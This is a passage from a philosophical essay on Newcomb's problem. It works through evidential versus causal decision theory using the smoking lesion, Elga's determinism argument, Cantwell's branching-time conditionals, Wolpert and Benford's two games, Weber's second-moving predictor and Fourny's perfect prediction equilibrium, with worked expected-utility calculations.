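The bracket is the difference the choice makes to the probability of a full box. The causal calculation has no such term. If the bracket is zero, the two theories agree exactly, and as long as it is no more than 0.01, both allow two-boxing. They disagree exactly where p1 + p2 exceeds 1.01. This region is the whole blue area of Giacopelli's square and covers a little under half of the square.

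Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, puts both theories into one formula. The value of an act A is

U(A) = the sum over all histories h of P_A(h) × v(h),

where P_A contains the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she does A. Evidential theory supposes an act by conditioning on it, as if she had learned that she was going to do it. Causal theory supposes it by asking what would happen if she did it. The formula works with either kind of supposition, and with others besides.

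Giacopelli is therefore right that a player can do without dominance. But she can't use expected utility to decide until she has chosen a kind of supposition. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing leads by 990,000 on the evidential weights, and two-boxing leads by 10,000 on the causal ones. Stalnaker, like Giacopelli, wanted a single principle of expected utility that was "universally applicable", but Stalnaker's principle recommended taking both boxes. Giacopelli gets the opposite answer because of the weights he chooses, and he doesn't defend that choice.

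His story about the oracle could supply a defence. If the oracle really travels to the choice and reports what it finds, the choice influences the contents of the box. The player then needs different dependency hypotheses, which are "the box is full if and only if I take one box", with a probability of, say, 0.9, and "the box is full if and only if I take both", with a probability of 0.1. Causal expected utility is now 900,000 for one-boxing and 110,000 for two-boxing, the same as Jeffrey's. Stalnaker limited his two-box answer to cases without backwards causation. Nozick doesn't say in his story that the choice influences the prediction, and two-boxers assume that it doesn't.

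### Reading the conditionals off a tree

Stalnaker's kind of conditional gives the one-boxer a possible argument. "If I were to take both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the box empty" sounds like good English, although it reasons from a different choice back to a different past. Cantwell (2012), in *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory*, thinks causal theorists caused this problem by using "if I were to". He would instead use conditionals that begin "if I take both boxes", and evaluate them on a tree of branching time like the ones in Belnap's theory.

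A history is live at a moment if it passes through that moment. To evaluate "if A, then B" on a history where A is true, we check whether B is true on that history. If A is false there, we check whether B is true on another live history where A is true. If A is false on every live history, the conditional has no truth value. The probability of a conditional is the probability that it is true, divided by the probability that it has a truth value.

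Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time about either choice and the player thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. The four histories then have these probabilities:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Takes both | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If her choice is still open, the tree is the one from the previous section, with two histories still possible at each of the later moments. "If I take one box, I get the million" is true on both histories with a full box and false on both with an empty one, so its probability is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. The same goes for "if I take both boxes, I get the million". The expected utility is therefore 500,000 for one-boxing and 510,000 for two-boxing.

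Cantwell's second tree is for a player whose choice is already settled, although she doesn't know which way. Only one history is possible at each moment of choice. "If I take one box, I get the million" is true on the history where she takes one box and the opaque box is full, false on the history where she takes one box and the opaque box is empty, and neither true nor false on the two histories where she takes both. Its probability is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. The probability of "If I take both boxes, I get the million" is 0.1. One-boxing therefore has an expected utility of 900,000, and two-boxing 110,000. In general, when it is already settled whether A is true, the probability of "if A, then B" is the probability of B given A, and Cantwell's causal formula becomes Jeffrey's.

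The box is already full or empty in both trees, so that fact alone isn't enough to give the two-box answer. The choice must also be open. Cantwell concludes that the usual story leaves out something the player needs to know. His approach lets a compatibilist compare two acts when only one of them is still possible, which choice cells couldn't do.

Cantwell finds the same split in a case by the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he doesn't want to die. He is fairly sure he isn't a psychopath, but he is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button. With Cantwell's sample probabilities, "if I press, things will turn out well" has a probability of about 82 per cent if Paul's choice is open and about 2 per cent if it is settled. Egan offered the case as a counterexample to causal decision theory, which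 usually recommends pressing. Cantwell's version of the theory recommends pressing only if the choice is open.

This makes the answer depend heavily on the player's views about determinism. Cantwell treats the two trees separately, but his formula also covers a player who isn't sure which one she is on. Let d be her probability that her choice is already settled, and keep the table of four histories above in either case. The probability of the million is then

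(0.5 − 0.05 d) / (1 − 0.5 d) if she takes one box, and

(0.5 − 0.45 d) / (1 − 0.5 d) if she takes both.

Cantwell's theory recommends one-boxing when the gap between these exceeds 0.01, which happens once d is above about 0.025. It therefore recommends taking both boxes only if the player is more than 97 per cent confident that her choice is open. Few causal theorists would be happy with that, since most of them argue for two-boxing on the ground that the filler has already finished, not from a firm belief in an open future.

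### What a causal theorist should bet on

Other causal theories keep recommending two boxes when the choice is already settled, but determinism causes them a different problem. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie has to take one of two bets on a proposition P:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins 10 dollars | loses 1 dollar |
| Bet 2 | wins 1 dollar | loses 10 dollars |

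P is about the causes of her choice, and she is certain that P is true if and only if she takes Bet 2. Bet 1 is $9 better than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, and nothing she does now can affect which it is. Causal decision theory therefore recommends Bet 1, even though she is certain to lose if she takes it and certain to win if she takes Bet 2.

Elga, who is drawn to causal decision theory, proves that the difficulty is general. Suppose a woman thinks that D, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature, is more likely true than false. In Elga's first case, she can endorse D by raising her hand or deny it by keeping her hand down. She cares only about being right, so surely she should raise it. In the second case, let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with the laws in D, implies that she raises her hand now. She gets a large prize if H is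 true and a small one if she keeps her hand down. This is Newcomb's problem with the distant past in place of the box, and a convinced two-boxer should keep her hand down however large the first prize is.

No theory that fits Elga's formula can give both answers. Write P_up for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand and P_down for those on the supposition that she doesn't. Then

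P_up(D) ≤ P_up(H) ≤ P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not D).

The outer steps follow from logic. If D is true and she raises her hand, the past must have implied that she would, so H is true. If she keeps her hand down and H is true, D must be false. Two-boxing requires the middle step, because if raising her hand made H more probable, a large enough prize would make raising it worthwhile. P_up(D) is the value of endorsing D in the first case, and P_down(not D) is the value of denying it. Endorsing D therefore never has a higher value than denying it, even though she believes D.

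As Elga describes it, the modified causal theory in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson, 2020) avoids the problem by excluding any combination of an act and a dependency hypothesis that would break the laws of nature. The modified theory gives up two-boxing when the distant past plays the role of the box, but it may still recommend two-boxing in Nozick's original story, where the laws need not rule out a mistaken prediction. Elga's proof is therefore a serious problem for anyone who defends two-boxing on the ground that the past is always fixed, but a smaller one for anyone who defends it only for ordinary predictors.

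### If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?

One-boxers have long taunted their opponents with this question. Two-boxers reply, by the same reasoning as in the frozen program, that most of them never had a million in front of them to take. Lewis adds that the predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally. The textbook chapter compares one-boxers to people who fly business class, who are generally richer than people who fly economy but didn't get rich by flying business class.

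Two-boxers might hope everyone could at least agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrational people. Lewis tried to establish this and couldn't. He imagined a predictor that fills the box only for players it expects to make the choice that evidential theory calls irrational, but every version of this story contradicts itself. If that choice is two-boxing, then two-boxers usually find the million, so two-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility and isn't irrational after all. The same thing happens if the choice is one-boxing. And if neither choice is irrational, the predictor never fills the box, which makes one-boxing worse by the contents of the visible box and therefore irrational.

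On the evidential view, a player can't expect to be rewarded for choosing irrationally, because expecting the reward would make the choice rational. One-boxers can consistently treat their wealth as a sign that they chose well, and two-boxers can consistently disagree. Lewis called this a standoff, in which taunting two-boxers about the one-boxers' wealth persuades only those who already accept the evidential weights.

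Gallow's one-boxer Erica tries to resolve the standoff by limiting which people we may compare. In an earlier game, she knew her box was empty, while a man called Fred knew his held the million, and Fred ended up richer. She argues that this doesn't make her irrational, because two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. By this test, she and the two-boxer Chloe faced the same choice, so the poorer result counts against Chloe. But the test includes the evidence about the box and leaves out its contents. Chloe thinks the contents are part of what a player has to choose from, so she can reject the test for the same reason she rejects the taunt.

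Some causal theorists concede part of the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a view on which someone who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, since this will lead the predictor to fill that box, but taking only that box when the time comes is still irrational. The forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* defends the same distinction against people who judge what is reasonable by who leaves with the most money. If someone paid us every time we sincerely believed the conclusion of a fallacious argument, it would be useful to be gullible, but the argument would still be fallacious. The comparison isn't perfect, because Newcomb's predictor rewards a choice, whatever reasoning led to it, and doesn't require the player to believe anything false.

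Evidential theory also faces an embarrassing example, which the textbook chapter credits to Skyrms. Suppose the predictor threatens to show the player what is in the opaque box unless she pays 100,000. An evidentialist who sees the contents will take both boxes whatever they are, because her choice is no longer evidence about them. If the predictor is 90 per cent accurate about her final choice, looking is worth 110,000 to her. Paying and then taking one box is worth 900,000 − 100,000 = 800,000. So she pays 100,000 to avoid free and relevant information. A causal theorist pays nothing, because she will take both boxes anyway.

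People who refuse to look do leave with more money, on average, than people who look. The evidentialist can point this out, but that reply repeats the taunt and will persuade only someone who already found the taunt persuasive.

### The smoking lesion

The best-known argument against evidential theory leaves out the predictor. Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. The textbook chapter gives smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, so that smoking and getting cancer is worth −9. The probability of cancer is 0.8 given that someone smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. Evidential expected utility is then

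0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 for smoking, and

0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 for not smoking.

Evidential theory seems to recommend not smoking, even though smoking is pleasant and does no harm in this case. Causal theory recommends smoking. If c is her probability of having cancer, which is the same whether or not she smokes, then smoking is worth 1 − 10c and not smoking is worth −10c. Smoking is better by 1 for every c, just as two-boxing is better by 10,000 for every q.

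Evidentialists answer with the tickle defence. The gene works by making people want to smoke, and a woman deciding whether to smoke can tell if she wants to. Suppose that 80 per cent of people with the urge get cancer and 20 per cent of people without it do, whether or not they smoke. If nearly everyone with the urge smokes and nearly everyone without it doesn't, the population will show roughly the correlation above. But a woman who feels the urge should use 0.8 as her probability of cancer for both acts. Smoking is then worth −7 to her and not smoking is worth 0.8 × (−10) = −8. For someone without the urge who would still enjoy a cigarette, the figures are −1 and −2. Smoking is better by 1 in both cases, so the two theories agree. The original comparison of −7 with −2 was between a smoker with the urge and a non-smoker without it.

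Neal's players who knew which group they belonged to were in the same position, and Nozick had a similar thought about the son who fears he has inherited a disease.

The defence works only if the agent can detect the inclination. Stalnaker had already blocked it in his letter by stipulating that his smoker has no independent way of finding out whether he has the inclination. He might then learn about it only from his own decision, in which case evidential theory does recommend that he stop. Such ignorance is possible, but it makes the case stranger, and the intuition that he should go on smoking may come from thinking about ordinary smokers, who know they want a cigarette.

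Newcomb's problem is harder to resolve this way, because the forecast is supposed to be accurate even for a player who knows her own inclinations and overrides them. If the predictor relied only on a scan of her brain last night, and she could remember exactly what the scan would have shown, an evidentialist would take both boxes too. An evidentialist has reason to take one box only if she can't find out everything the predictor knew.

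Stalnaker's smoker also shows how causal expected utility handles the mixed cases that Nozick set aside. He isn't sure whether smoking causes cancer or only shares a cause with it. Let h be his probability that smoking is a cause. If it is, smoking raises his chance of cancer from 0.2 to 0.8, and if it isn't, smoking doesn't affect that chance. Smoking therefore brings a gain of 1 and an expected loss of h × 0.6 × 10 = 6h, so he should stop if h exceeds one sixth. Stalnaker thought the two hypotheses equally likely, so his smoker should stop. With the evidential weights and no tickle, h makes no difference, and he should stop even if he is sure that smoking is harmless.

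### Scoring the theories

The argument about riches compares people who happen to choose differently. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, tries to make this comparison precise by asking what would happen if everyone followed the same theory. He complains that philosophers often declare one theory better than another without saying how they measure performance.

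He uses a set of structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable as a function of its causes and a random term that stands for everything else. To find out what would happen if someone set a variable to a certain value, we replace that variable's equation with the value. E(U | A = a) is the average utility of the people who in fact do a, and E(U(a)) is the average utility if someone set everyone's act to a. An evidential theorist picks the act with the highest E(U | A = a), and a causal theorist picks the one with the highest E(U(a)), each according to her own model of the world.

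For Newcomb's problem, Sjölander lets the player's decision theory influence both her act and the prediction, but draws no arrow from the act to the prediction. Her winnings are the visible sum if she takes both boxes, plus the million if the predictor expected her to take one. Setting the act by hand leaves the prediction alone, so two-boxing has the higher E(U(a)) by 10,000. One-boxing has the higher E(U | A = a) if the predictor forecasts two-boxing sufficiently more often for two-boxers than for one-boxers:

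p1 − (1 − p2) > 10,000 / 1,000,000.

This is the threshold of 1.01 again, now from a model that keeps the objective facts separate from the player's beliefs about them.

He then scores a theory by the average utility if a policy-maker could make everyone follow it, for example through education. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box forecast would be higher if everyone followed causal theory than if everyone followed evidential theory. Assuming that evidential theory leads everyone to one-box, causal theory scores higher when

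Δ < 0.01

with Giacopelli's payoffs. If the predictor can tell perfectly which theory someone follows, Δ is 1 and evidential theory wins by 990,000. If it goes only by things like age and schooling, which a change of theory wouldn't affect, Δ is 0 and causal theory wins by 10,000.

The second result is surprising, because such a predictor can still be very accurate. Suppose older people mostly take one box, younger people mostly take both, and the predictor goes by age. Then p1 + p2 can be far above 1.01, and an evidentialist who uses those rates takes one box. But if everyone became an evidentialist, the predictor would still fill boxes for the old and leave them empty for the young, so each person would give up 10,000 without changing what was in the other box. A high correlation between choice and forecast is therefore not enough to make evidential theory the better policy, because the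 forecast has to respond to the theory people follow.

An evidentialist could fairly object that Sjölander defines her theory with population averages, which a player who knows her own age and how the predictor works wouldn't use. He notes that these averages may be wrong for an individual, and proposes a third theory, personal decision theory, on which each agent maximises her own utility when her act is set by intervention. If 60 per cent of people are better off smoking and 40 per cent are better off not smoking, everyone smokes under causal theory as he defines it, while under personal theory each person does what is better for her. He proves that personal theory is optimal when agents' models are correct and their theory affects their utility only through their acts. Newcomb's predictor violates the second condition because it can reward people for the theory itself. Personal theory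 recommends taking both boxes and, on his assumptions, scores the same as causal theory. It has no evidential counterpart, though the tickle defence would play a similar role.

Sjölander also finds that a theory that takes both boxes with some small probability can outscore both evidential and causal expected utility, if the predictor reacts weakly enough to a small probability of two-boxing. Nozick's rule that the Being leaves the box empty for players who decide at random was meant to prevent this.

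Sjölander's score is itself an expected utility, calculated on the supposition that someone changes the player's theory before the forecast. Causal decision theory instead supposes that the player changes her act after the forecast. A causal theorist can therefore agree that a school should bring up its pupils as one-boxers when Δ is large, and still take both boxes once they have been filled. To use the score as a reason for leaving the 10,000 behind, the player would first have to accept that she should evaluate her theory rather than her act.

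## Which comes first, the choice or the prediction

Evidential and causal expected utility give different answers to Newcomb's problem only if the choice has no effect on what is in the opaque box. In Giacopelli's story the choice does seem to have an effect, because the oracle travels to the future and sees it before the filler acts. Other writers have varied the order of events, or what depends on what, without time travel.

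### If the oracle really makes the trip

If the oracle literally visits the future, the choice helps to fill the box, so causal theory also recommends one-boxing. But this is a different problem from Nozick's. Neal points out that Nozick explicitly declined to consider influence backwards in time. *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne, 2024) cites a stricter view from James Joyce, whose definition of a Newcomb problem requires the player to believe that her act won't affect the prediction. Huw Price calls that restriction a matter of terminology. Whichever way we use the name, a verdict about an oracle that visits the future doesn't carry over to a predictor that only studies the player beforehand.

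Bourne and Caddick Bourne doubt that even a real view of the future obliges a causal theorist to take one box. In their test case, whoever fills the opaque box receives an accurate record from the future of how many boxes the player actually takes, and puts in the million if and only if the record shows one. A player can still decide to take both and fail, perhaps because an accident leaves her able to grasp only the opaque box. They think she can reason that if the opaque box is empty, she will at least get the smaller sum by taking both. If it is full, she will leave with the million anyway, because something will stop her from taking the other box. They think causal theory allows her to try for both boxes but doesn't require it.

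The comparison with "nothing" is a mistake, because nobody leaves this game with nothing. The record is accurate, so an empty box means that the player ends up taking both. With Giacopelli's payoffs, the results are:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Decides on one box | 1,000,000 | 10,000 (an accident makes her take both) |
| Decides on both boxes | 1,000,000 (an accident stops her) | 10,000 |

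If we hold the contents fixed, the two decisions tie, so two-boxing loses its usual advantage of 10,000. A causal theorist shouldn't hold them fixed anyway, since the decision influences them. If accidents of either kind happen with probability e, deciding on one box is ahead by 990,000 × (1 − 2e), so it is the better decision unless accidents thwart at least half of all decisions.

### News from the future without control

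Information from the future doesn't always give the player influence over the outcome she wants. Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, defines foreknowledge as information about a future event that is caused by the event itself. His example is two Christmas gifts, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You are about to put a reindeer sticker on one of them, and an oracle tells you that the gift you put it on contains the toy.

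You may be tempted to put the sticker on your own gift, and Christopher Hitchcock has proposed a version of causal theory that recommends doing so. On his rule, you first suppose the act and then take the oracle's news into account. The news makes you certain that you have the toy if you suppose that the sticker goes on your gift, and certain that you have the coal if you suppose that it goes on your sister's.

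Gallow thinks causal theorists should resist this, because the sticker doesn't change what Santa packed. He asks you to imagine that your sister is choosing whether to pay 90 dollars to put the sticker on your gift. She wants you to have the toy, but you have looked inside and seen that it is already yours, so you know she would be paying 90 dollars for a decoration. This may not persuade an evidentialist, but it should persuade someone who already takes both of Newcomb's boxes.

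Gallow also has to say what would have happened if you had chosen differently, given that the oracle has already spoken. He imagines a choice that doesn't depend on anything before it, and then works out what that choice would affect. A different choice about the sticker would have left the gifts unchanged and made the oracle's statement false, or more likely led the oracle to say something else. By the same method, a different choice in Giacopelli's game would have changed the contents of the box, because it would have led to a different report, and the filler acts on the report. The player's choice therefore affects what the filler does, even though the filler acts first.

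So the case for one-boxing needs a causal path from the choice to the box's contents. Price tests this with an example involving a fair coin. God offers you a box that will contain a million pounds if the coin lands tails and nothing if it lands heads, and the option of an extra 1,000 pounds. Satan, who has a crystal ball, adds that in future cases the coin lands tails 99 per cent of the time when people take only the box, and heads 99 per cent of the time when they also take the extra money. Price thinks you should take only the box, although you have no ordinary influence on the coin. He concludes that we should define causal dependence by what a good evidential reasoner would treat as relevant to her decision.

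This would make the two theories agree, but only by changing what "cause" means. Gallow shows that a causal theorist can use Satan's kind of information without changing that meaning. Suppose a ticket costs 50 dollars and pays 150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle says it will land tails. Calculating with the coin's 50 per cent chance makes the ticket worth 25 dollars, which is absurd, since you know it will lose. Gallow instead holds fixed how the coin actually lands, because buying a ticket doesn't affect it, and lets the oracle's news change only how probable you think tails is. The ticket is then worth minus 50 dollars. By the same principle, a player in Price's game holds the coin's result fixed and takes both boxes.

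Lewis was less sure about such cases. In a 1982 letter, he imagined a knight who could spend everything he has on armour before a battle. In a later version with numbers, the armour raises his chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.99, and a crystal ball has told him that he will survive. Lewis had "no idea" whether the knight should buy the armour. Gallow's principle about the coin doesn't apply here, because armour does affect survival. But the difficulty arises because the knight has heard the outcome. Giacopelli's player hears nothing from the oracle, so she can still ask what each choice would bring about. The case for one-boxing in the literal story therefore stands.

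The philosopher Nikk Effingham wants to extend that result to time-travel cases generally. In one of them, a newspaper from tomorrow reports that a person with one thumb will find a statue you badly want. Everyone at the dig seems to have two thumbs, and you have a pair of clippers. Effingham thinks even a causal theorist should cut off a thumb. Bourne and Caddick Bourne answer that losing a thumb doesn't help anyone find a statue, and that some other person with one thumb might find it. If we rule that out by holding fixed that everyone else has two thumbs, we have in effect assumed that you will find the statue, so you don't need to do anything to bring it about. They seem right that the clippers are no more useful than the sticker.

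### Who sets which probability

The physicist Gregory Benford, who worked with William Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box because he saw no reason to fight a God-like being. Benford and Newcomb had also published together on time machines that use faster-than-light particles. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) analyze the problem without a time machine and hold that the story doesn't specify which of two games the player is in.

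They treat the choice and the prediction as two variables with a joint probability, which we can split in two ways:

P(choice and prediction) = P(prediction given choice) × P(choice)

P(choice and prediction) = P(choice given prediction) × P(prediction)

Both equations are true of any two variables, so choosing one does not by itself settle whether the choice or the prediction comes first. That depends on who controls each factor. Wolpert and Benford invent two players, Fearful and Realist, who disagree about this.

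Fearful thinks she sets only P(choice), while the predictor sets P(prediction given choice), which amounts to setting the accuracy rates p1 and p2. Giacopelli's formula then gives the expected payoff of each act, so with his prizes she should take one box whenever p1 + p2 is above 1.01.

Realist thinks the predictor sets P(prediction), and with it q, the probability that the box is full, while he himself sets P(choice given prediction). He doesn't know the prediction, so his probability of taking one box must be the same whatever the prediction is. The expected payoffs are then the same as in the causal calculation, and he should take both boxes whatever q is.

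Both players maximise expected utility. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's problem describes the game unclearly, and that expected utility and dominance do not conflict in it. Once someone specifies which game is being played, the right choice follows.

They then prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right with probability a about either choice, where a is more than one half, and the player takes both boxes with probability z. The joint probabilities are:

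| | Takes both | Takes one |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts both | a z | (1 − a)(1 − z) |
| Predicts one | (1 − a) z | a (1 − z) |

Realist needs the odds of his taking both boxes to be the same in each row:

a z / [(1 − a)(1 − z)] = (1 − a) z / [a (1 − z)].

If z is neither 0 nor 1, we can cancel z and 1 − z. This leaves a² = (1 − a)², which is true only if a is one half. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, for example, someone who takes both boxes half the time does so in 90 per cent of the games where the predictor expected it and in 10 per cent of the others. Realist's choice therefore can't have a probability of one half under both predictions.

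The algebra allows z = 0 and z = 1. A player who is certain to take both boxes does so with probability 1 whatever the prediction was, and Nozick's rules discourage randomising anyway. Wolpert and Benford cover this case with another argument. If the predictor is perfect, a player who settles on one box makes it certain that the predictor forecast one box, so she fixes P(prediction), which Realist thought only the predictor could set. The argument extends to imperfect predictors. The probability of a one-box forecast is p2 if she takes one box and 1 − p1 if she takes both, and these are equal only on the independence line.

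*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), a fuller version of the paper, finds no compromise between the games. Some pairs of settings break the laws of probability if the player sets P(choice given prediction) while the predictor sets P(prediction given choice), or if each may use the settings from either game. If the player instead sets P(choice) and the predictor sets P(prediction), with choice and prediction independent, the result is Realist's game.

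### Accuracy, time and the predictor's skill

Wolpert and Benford call perfect accuracy a red herring because the two games are incompatible at almost any level of accuracy. That is true, but accuracy still affects what Fearful should do. If p1 + p2 is below 1.01, Fearful takes both boxes too. The fuller version of the paper recommends one box to her only if the predictor is accurate enough. It also calls the players' utilities irrelevant. The prizes don't affect whether the games are compatible, but they do determine the 1.01 threshold.

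They also argue that reversing time changes nothing. None of their equations depends on when anything happens, so the "prediction" could come after the choice, and the predictor could even watch the player choose. Fearful then worries that the predictor will see what she does. Realist has to believe that he can hide his choice so well that the predictor can only guess, which makes his position look much less attractive than in the original story.

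The order matters to a causal theorist. If the filler watches her choose and then fills the box, she takes one box. If the filler finishes before she chooses, she takes both. The joint probabilities can be the same in both cases, so she must be relying on something else. Wolpert and Benford say that they don't need the controversial notion of causality. Yet they decide between the games by asking who can set which probability, and they grant in a footnote that the choice causally influences the prediction in Fearful's game.

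Neal objects to the other game, Realist, because it assumes that the prediction is probabilistically independent of the choice. Neal says this removes the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. A two-boxer doesn't need to assume independence, since causal decision theory weights the payoffs by q however accurate the predictor is.

I think Neal's objection defeats the claim that the paradox is only an ambiguity. Fearful and Realist disagree about how choices and predictions are related, and we could settle that by looking at the predictor's record. But Lewis and a one-boxer can agree about every number in that record and still choose differently.

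### A predictor that may move second

Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, makes the order of moves uncertain. The predictor puts something in the opaque box, and the player chooses without seeing it. The predictor may then get a chance to observe her choice and change the contents before she receives them. Weber assumes only that the predictor prefers to be right, so if it gets the chance, it leaves a million for a one-boxer and nothing for a two-boxer.

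Let m be the player's probability that the predictor gets this chance, and let b be the amount it puts in the box at first, either 0 or 1,000,000. If money is all that matters to her and she is neutral about risk, then

U(one-boxing) = (1 − m) b + 1,000,000 m,

U(two-boxing) = (1 − m) b + 10,000.

The terms with b are the same, so one-boxing is at least as good when 1,000,000 m ≥ 10,000, that is, when

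m ≥ 0.01.

The threshold is the smaller prize divided by the larger one. With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, a probability of one in a thousand is enough.

This is a causal calculation. The number m is her probability for the hypothesis that the box will be full if and only if she takes one box. She gives the remaining probability to the hypotheses on which her choice doesn't affect the contents. If she fully accepts Nozick's story, in which the predictor has finished before she chooses, m is 0 and she takes both boxes.

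Someone who met such a predictor in real life might well have more than a 1 per cent doubt about that. Neal mentions McKay, who considers whether a player faced with a perfect record should suspect cheating. The record would support that suspicion, since someone who could switch the boxes' contents after seeing the choice would never be wrong. Weber's threshold may therefore help explain why one-boxing appeals to people who would otherwise reason causally, but it doesn't settle what to do if the contents really are fixed before the player chooses.

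Weber's predictor also needs no special insight into people. If it knows m, it is always right, because players with m below 0.01 take both boxes and the rest take one. If it doesn't know m, it can still do well. For example, if players' values of m are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a predictor that always forecasts one-boxing is right for about 99 players in 100 with Giacopelli's prizes. Weber thinks such a figure fits the usual story, but this predictor is wrong about every two-boxer, so its record wouldn't show a player that two-boxing goes with an empty box.

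Players who aren't neutral about risk have two thresholds, because the value of the extra 10,000 depends on whether the box starts out empty or full. Weber gives general formulas, and two simple utility functions show how they work:

| Utility of a sum of money | Threshold for m if the box starts empty | Threshold for m if it starts full |
|---|---|---|
| The sum itself | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Its square root (averse to risk) | 0.1 | about 0.0055 |
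| Its square (fond of risk) | 0.0001 | about 0.02 |

A risk-averse player with m = 0.05 takes both boxes if she thinks the opaque box starts empty, and only one if she thinks it starts full. Either forecast can therefore come true because she expects it. Weber reports a single equilibrium here, with a full box, but an empty box is also an equilibrium by the same test.

A risk-lover with m = 0.01 does the opposite. She takes one box if she thinks it starts empty and both if she thinks it starts full, so any definite forecast that she can work out will be wrong. Weber finds that the predictor can be sure of predicting her correctly only by threatening to leave the box empty whatever she does. She has no reason to believe the threat, because a predictor that saw her take one box would want to fill it.

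### A past that depends on the choice

In the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's account, the prediction depends on the choice, but the choice does not cause it. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) separates causal dependence from counterfactual dependence. One event depends counterfactually on another if it would have been different had the other been different. Two clocks set by the same radio signal can depend on each other in this way, although neither affects the other. If one clock had shown a different time, we might say, the signal would have been different, and the other clock would have shown a different time too.

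Dupuy calls the ordinary view of the past "occurring time". In occurring time, the prediction would have been the same if the player had chosen differently, so a two-boxer who got 10,000 would have got nothing by taking one box. In "projected time", the predictor would have foreseen the different choice as well, so a one-boxer who got 1,000,000 would have got only 10,000 by taking both. Fourny and colleagues consider both views rational. On their account, one-boxers and two-boxers both maximise utility and disagree only about what would have happened if the player had chosen differently.

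They build a solution for other games on the second view. It applies to games in which players move in turn, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two outcomes. Everyone foresees the actual outcome, everyone knows that everyone does, and they would have foreseen any other outcome that had occurred instead. Fourny and colleagues find the outcome by elimination, starting from the first move:

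- They discard an outcome if a player on the way to it, foreseeing it, could turn off into a branch where every remaining outcome is better for that player.
- If every remaining outcome in one branch is better for the player whose turn it is than every remaining outcome elsewhere, the player takes that branch, and they discard the others.

They repeat these steps until one outcome is left, which they call the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium. They prove that there is always exactly one, and that no other outcome is better for both players.

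*Contingent free choice* (Fourny, 2019) works through a small example. Peter, a baker, can give Mary a loaf or keep it. If he gives it to her, she can pay or not.

| | Peter's payoff | Mary's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Peter keeps the loaf | 0 | 0 |
| Peter gives it, Mary doesn't pay | −1 | 2 |
| Peter gives it, Mary pays | 1 | 1 |

Game theorists usually start from the last move. Once Mary has the loaf, she does better by not paying, which gets her 2 instead of 1. Peter expects this and keeps the loaf, because 0 is better for him than −1. They both get nothing, although both would prefer the outcome in which she pays.

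Suppose Peter predicts perfectly. If Mary were going to take the loaf and not pay, he would have foreseen it and kept the loaf, so that outcome can be discarded. Peter then compares 0 for keeping the loaf with 1 for giving it to her, and gives it to her. Mary pays, because paying is the only outcome left on her branch, and each of them gets 1.

A two-boxer will object that Mary already has the loaf, that nothing prevents her from walking out, and that she would be better off by 1 if she did. Fourny and colleagues answer that Mary rules this out herself, because she would never have received the loaf if she were going to walk out. This answer works only if Peter's prediction would have been correct whatever she did, which the two-boxer denies.

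Mary's case is also harder for a one-boxer than the usual Newcomb problem, because she can see what Peter has done. She is like a player who sees the million in a glass box and is supposed to leave the smaller sum behind. Someone might accept one-boxing when the box is opaque and still think that Mary has no self-interested reason to pay.

### Two meanings of a free choice

Fourny traces the disagreement to what it means to choose freely. He calls a choice independent if nothing depends on it except what it could have caused. He states this as two conditions. Let A be any option, and let Q be any fact that the choice can't influence, such as what is already in the box. The first condition is that Q is true exactly when "if the agent did A, Q would be true" is true. The second is that the choice gives no information about Q:

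P(Q given A) = P(Q).

A choice is free in his weaker, "contingent" sense if, for each option, there is some possible world in which the agent takes it. These worlds can have different pasts, so a predictor can be right in all of them. With such a predictor, "if she took both boxes, the predictor would have forecast it" is true even when she takes only one.

Fourny regards his approach as causal decision theory with contingent free choice, since it weights payoffs by the probabilities of conditionals, as Stalnaker's formula does. But in Fourny's conditionals, a different choice can imply a different past. If the predictor is right in every possible world, "if I took one box, the opaque box would be full" has probability 1, and "if I took both, the opaque box would be full" has probability 0. Stalnaker's formula, which led him to recommend two-boxing, then gives one-boxing an expected utility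 of 1,000,000 and two-boxing 10,000.

Fourny points to pairs of entangled particles to show that such dependence exists in nature. When two distant physicists measure their particles along the same axis, they always get matching results. If one had found "down" instead of "up", the other would have too, although no signal passes between them. But a physicist chooses the axis, not the result, so the example doesn't show that anything depends on a choice in this way.

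Giacopelli's entangled events are also linked without either causing the other. If he had stipulated such a link between the choice and the forecast, the oracle would not have needed to travel to the future. But he would then have had to defend the conditional "if she took both boxes, the forecast would have been different", which is easy to accept when the oracle has made the trip.

Fourny's definition of an independent choice has the same weakness as Realist's game. It requires the choice to be uninformative about the contents, so it also leaves the predictor with no skill. Fourny attributes this assumption to causal theory, but a causal theorist can accept the condition about conditionals and reject the one about information. With a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, her probabilities are in the last row:

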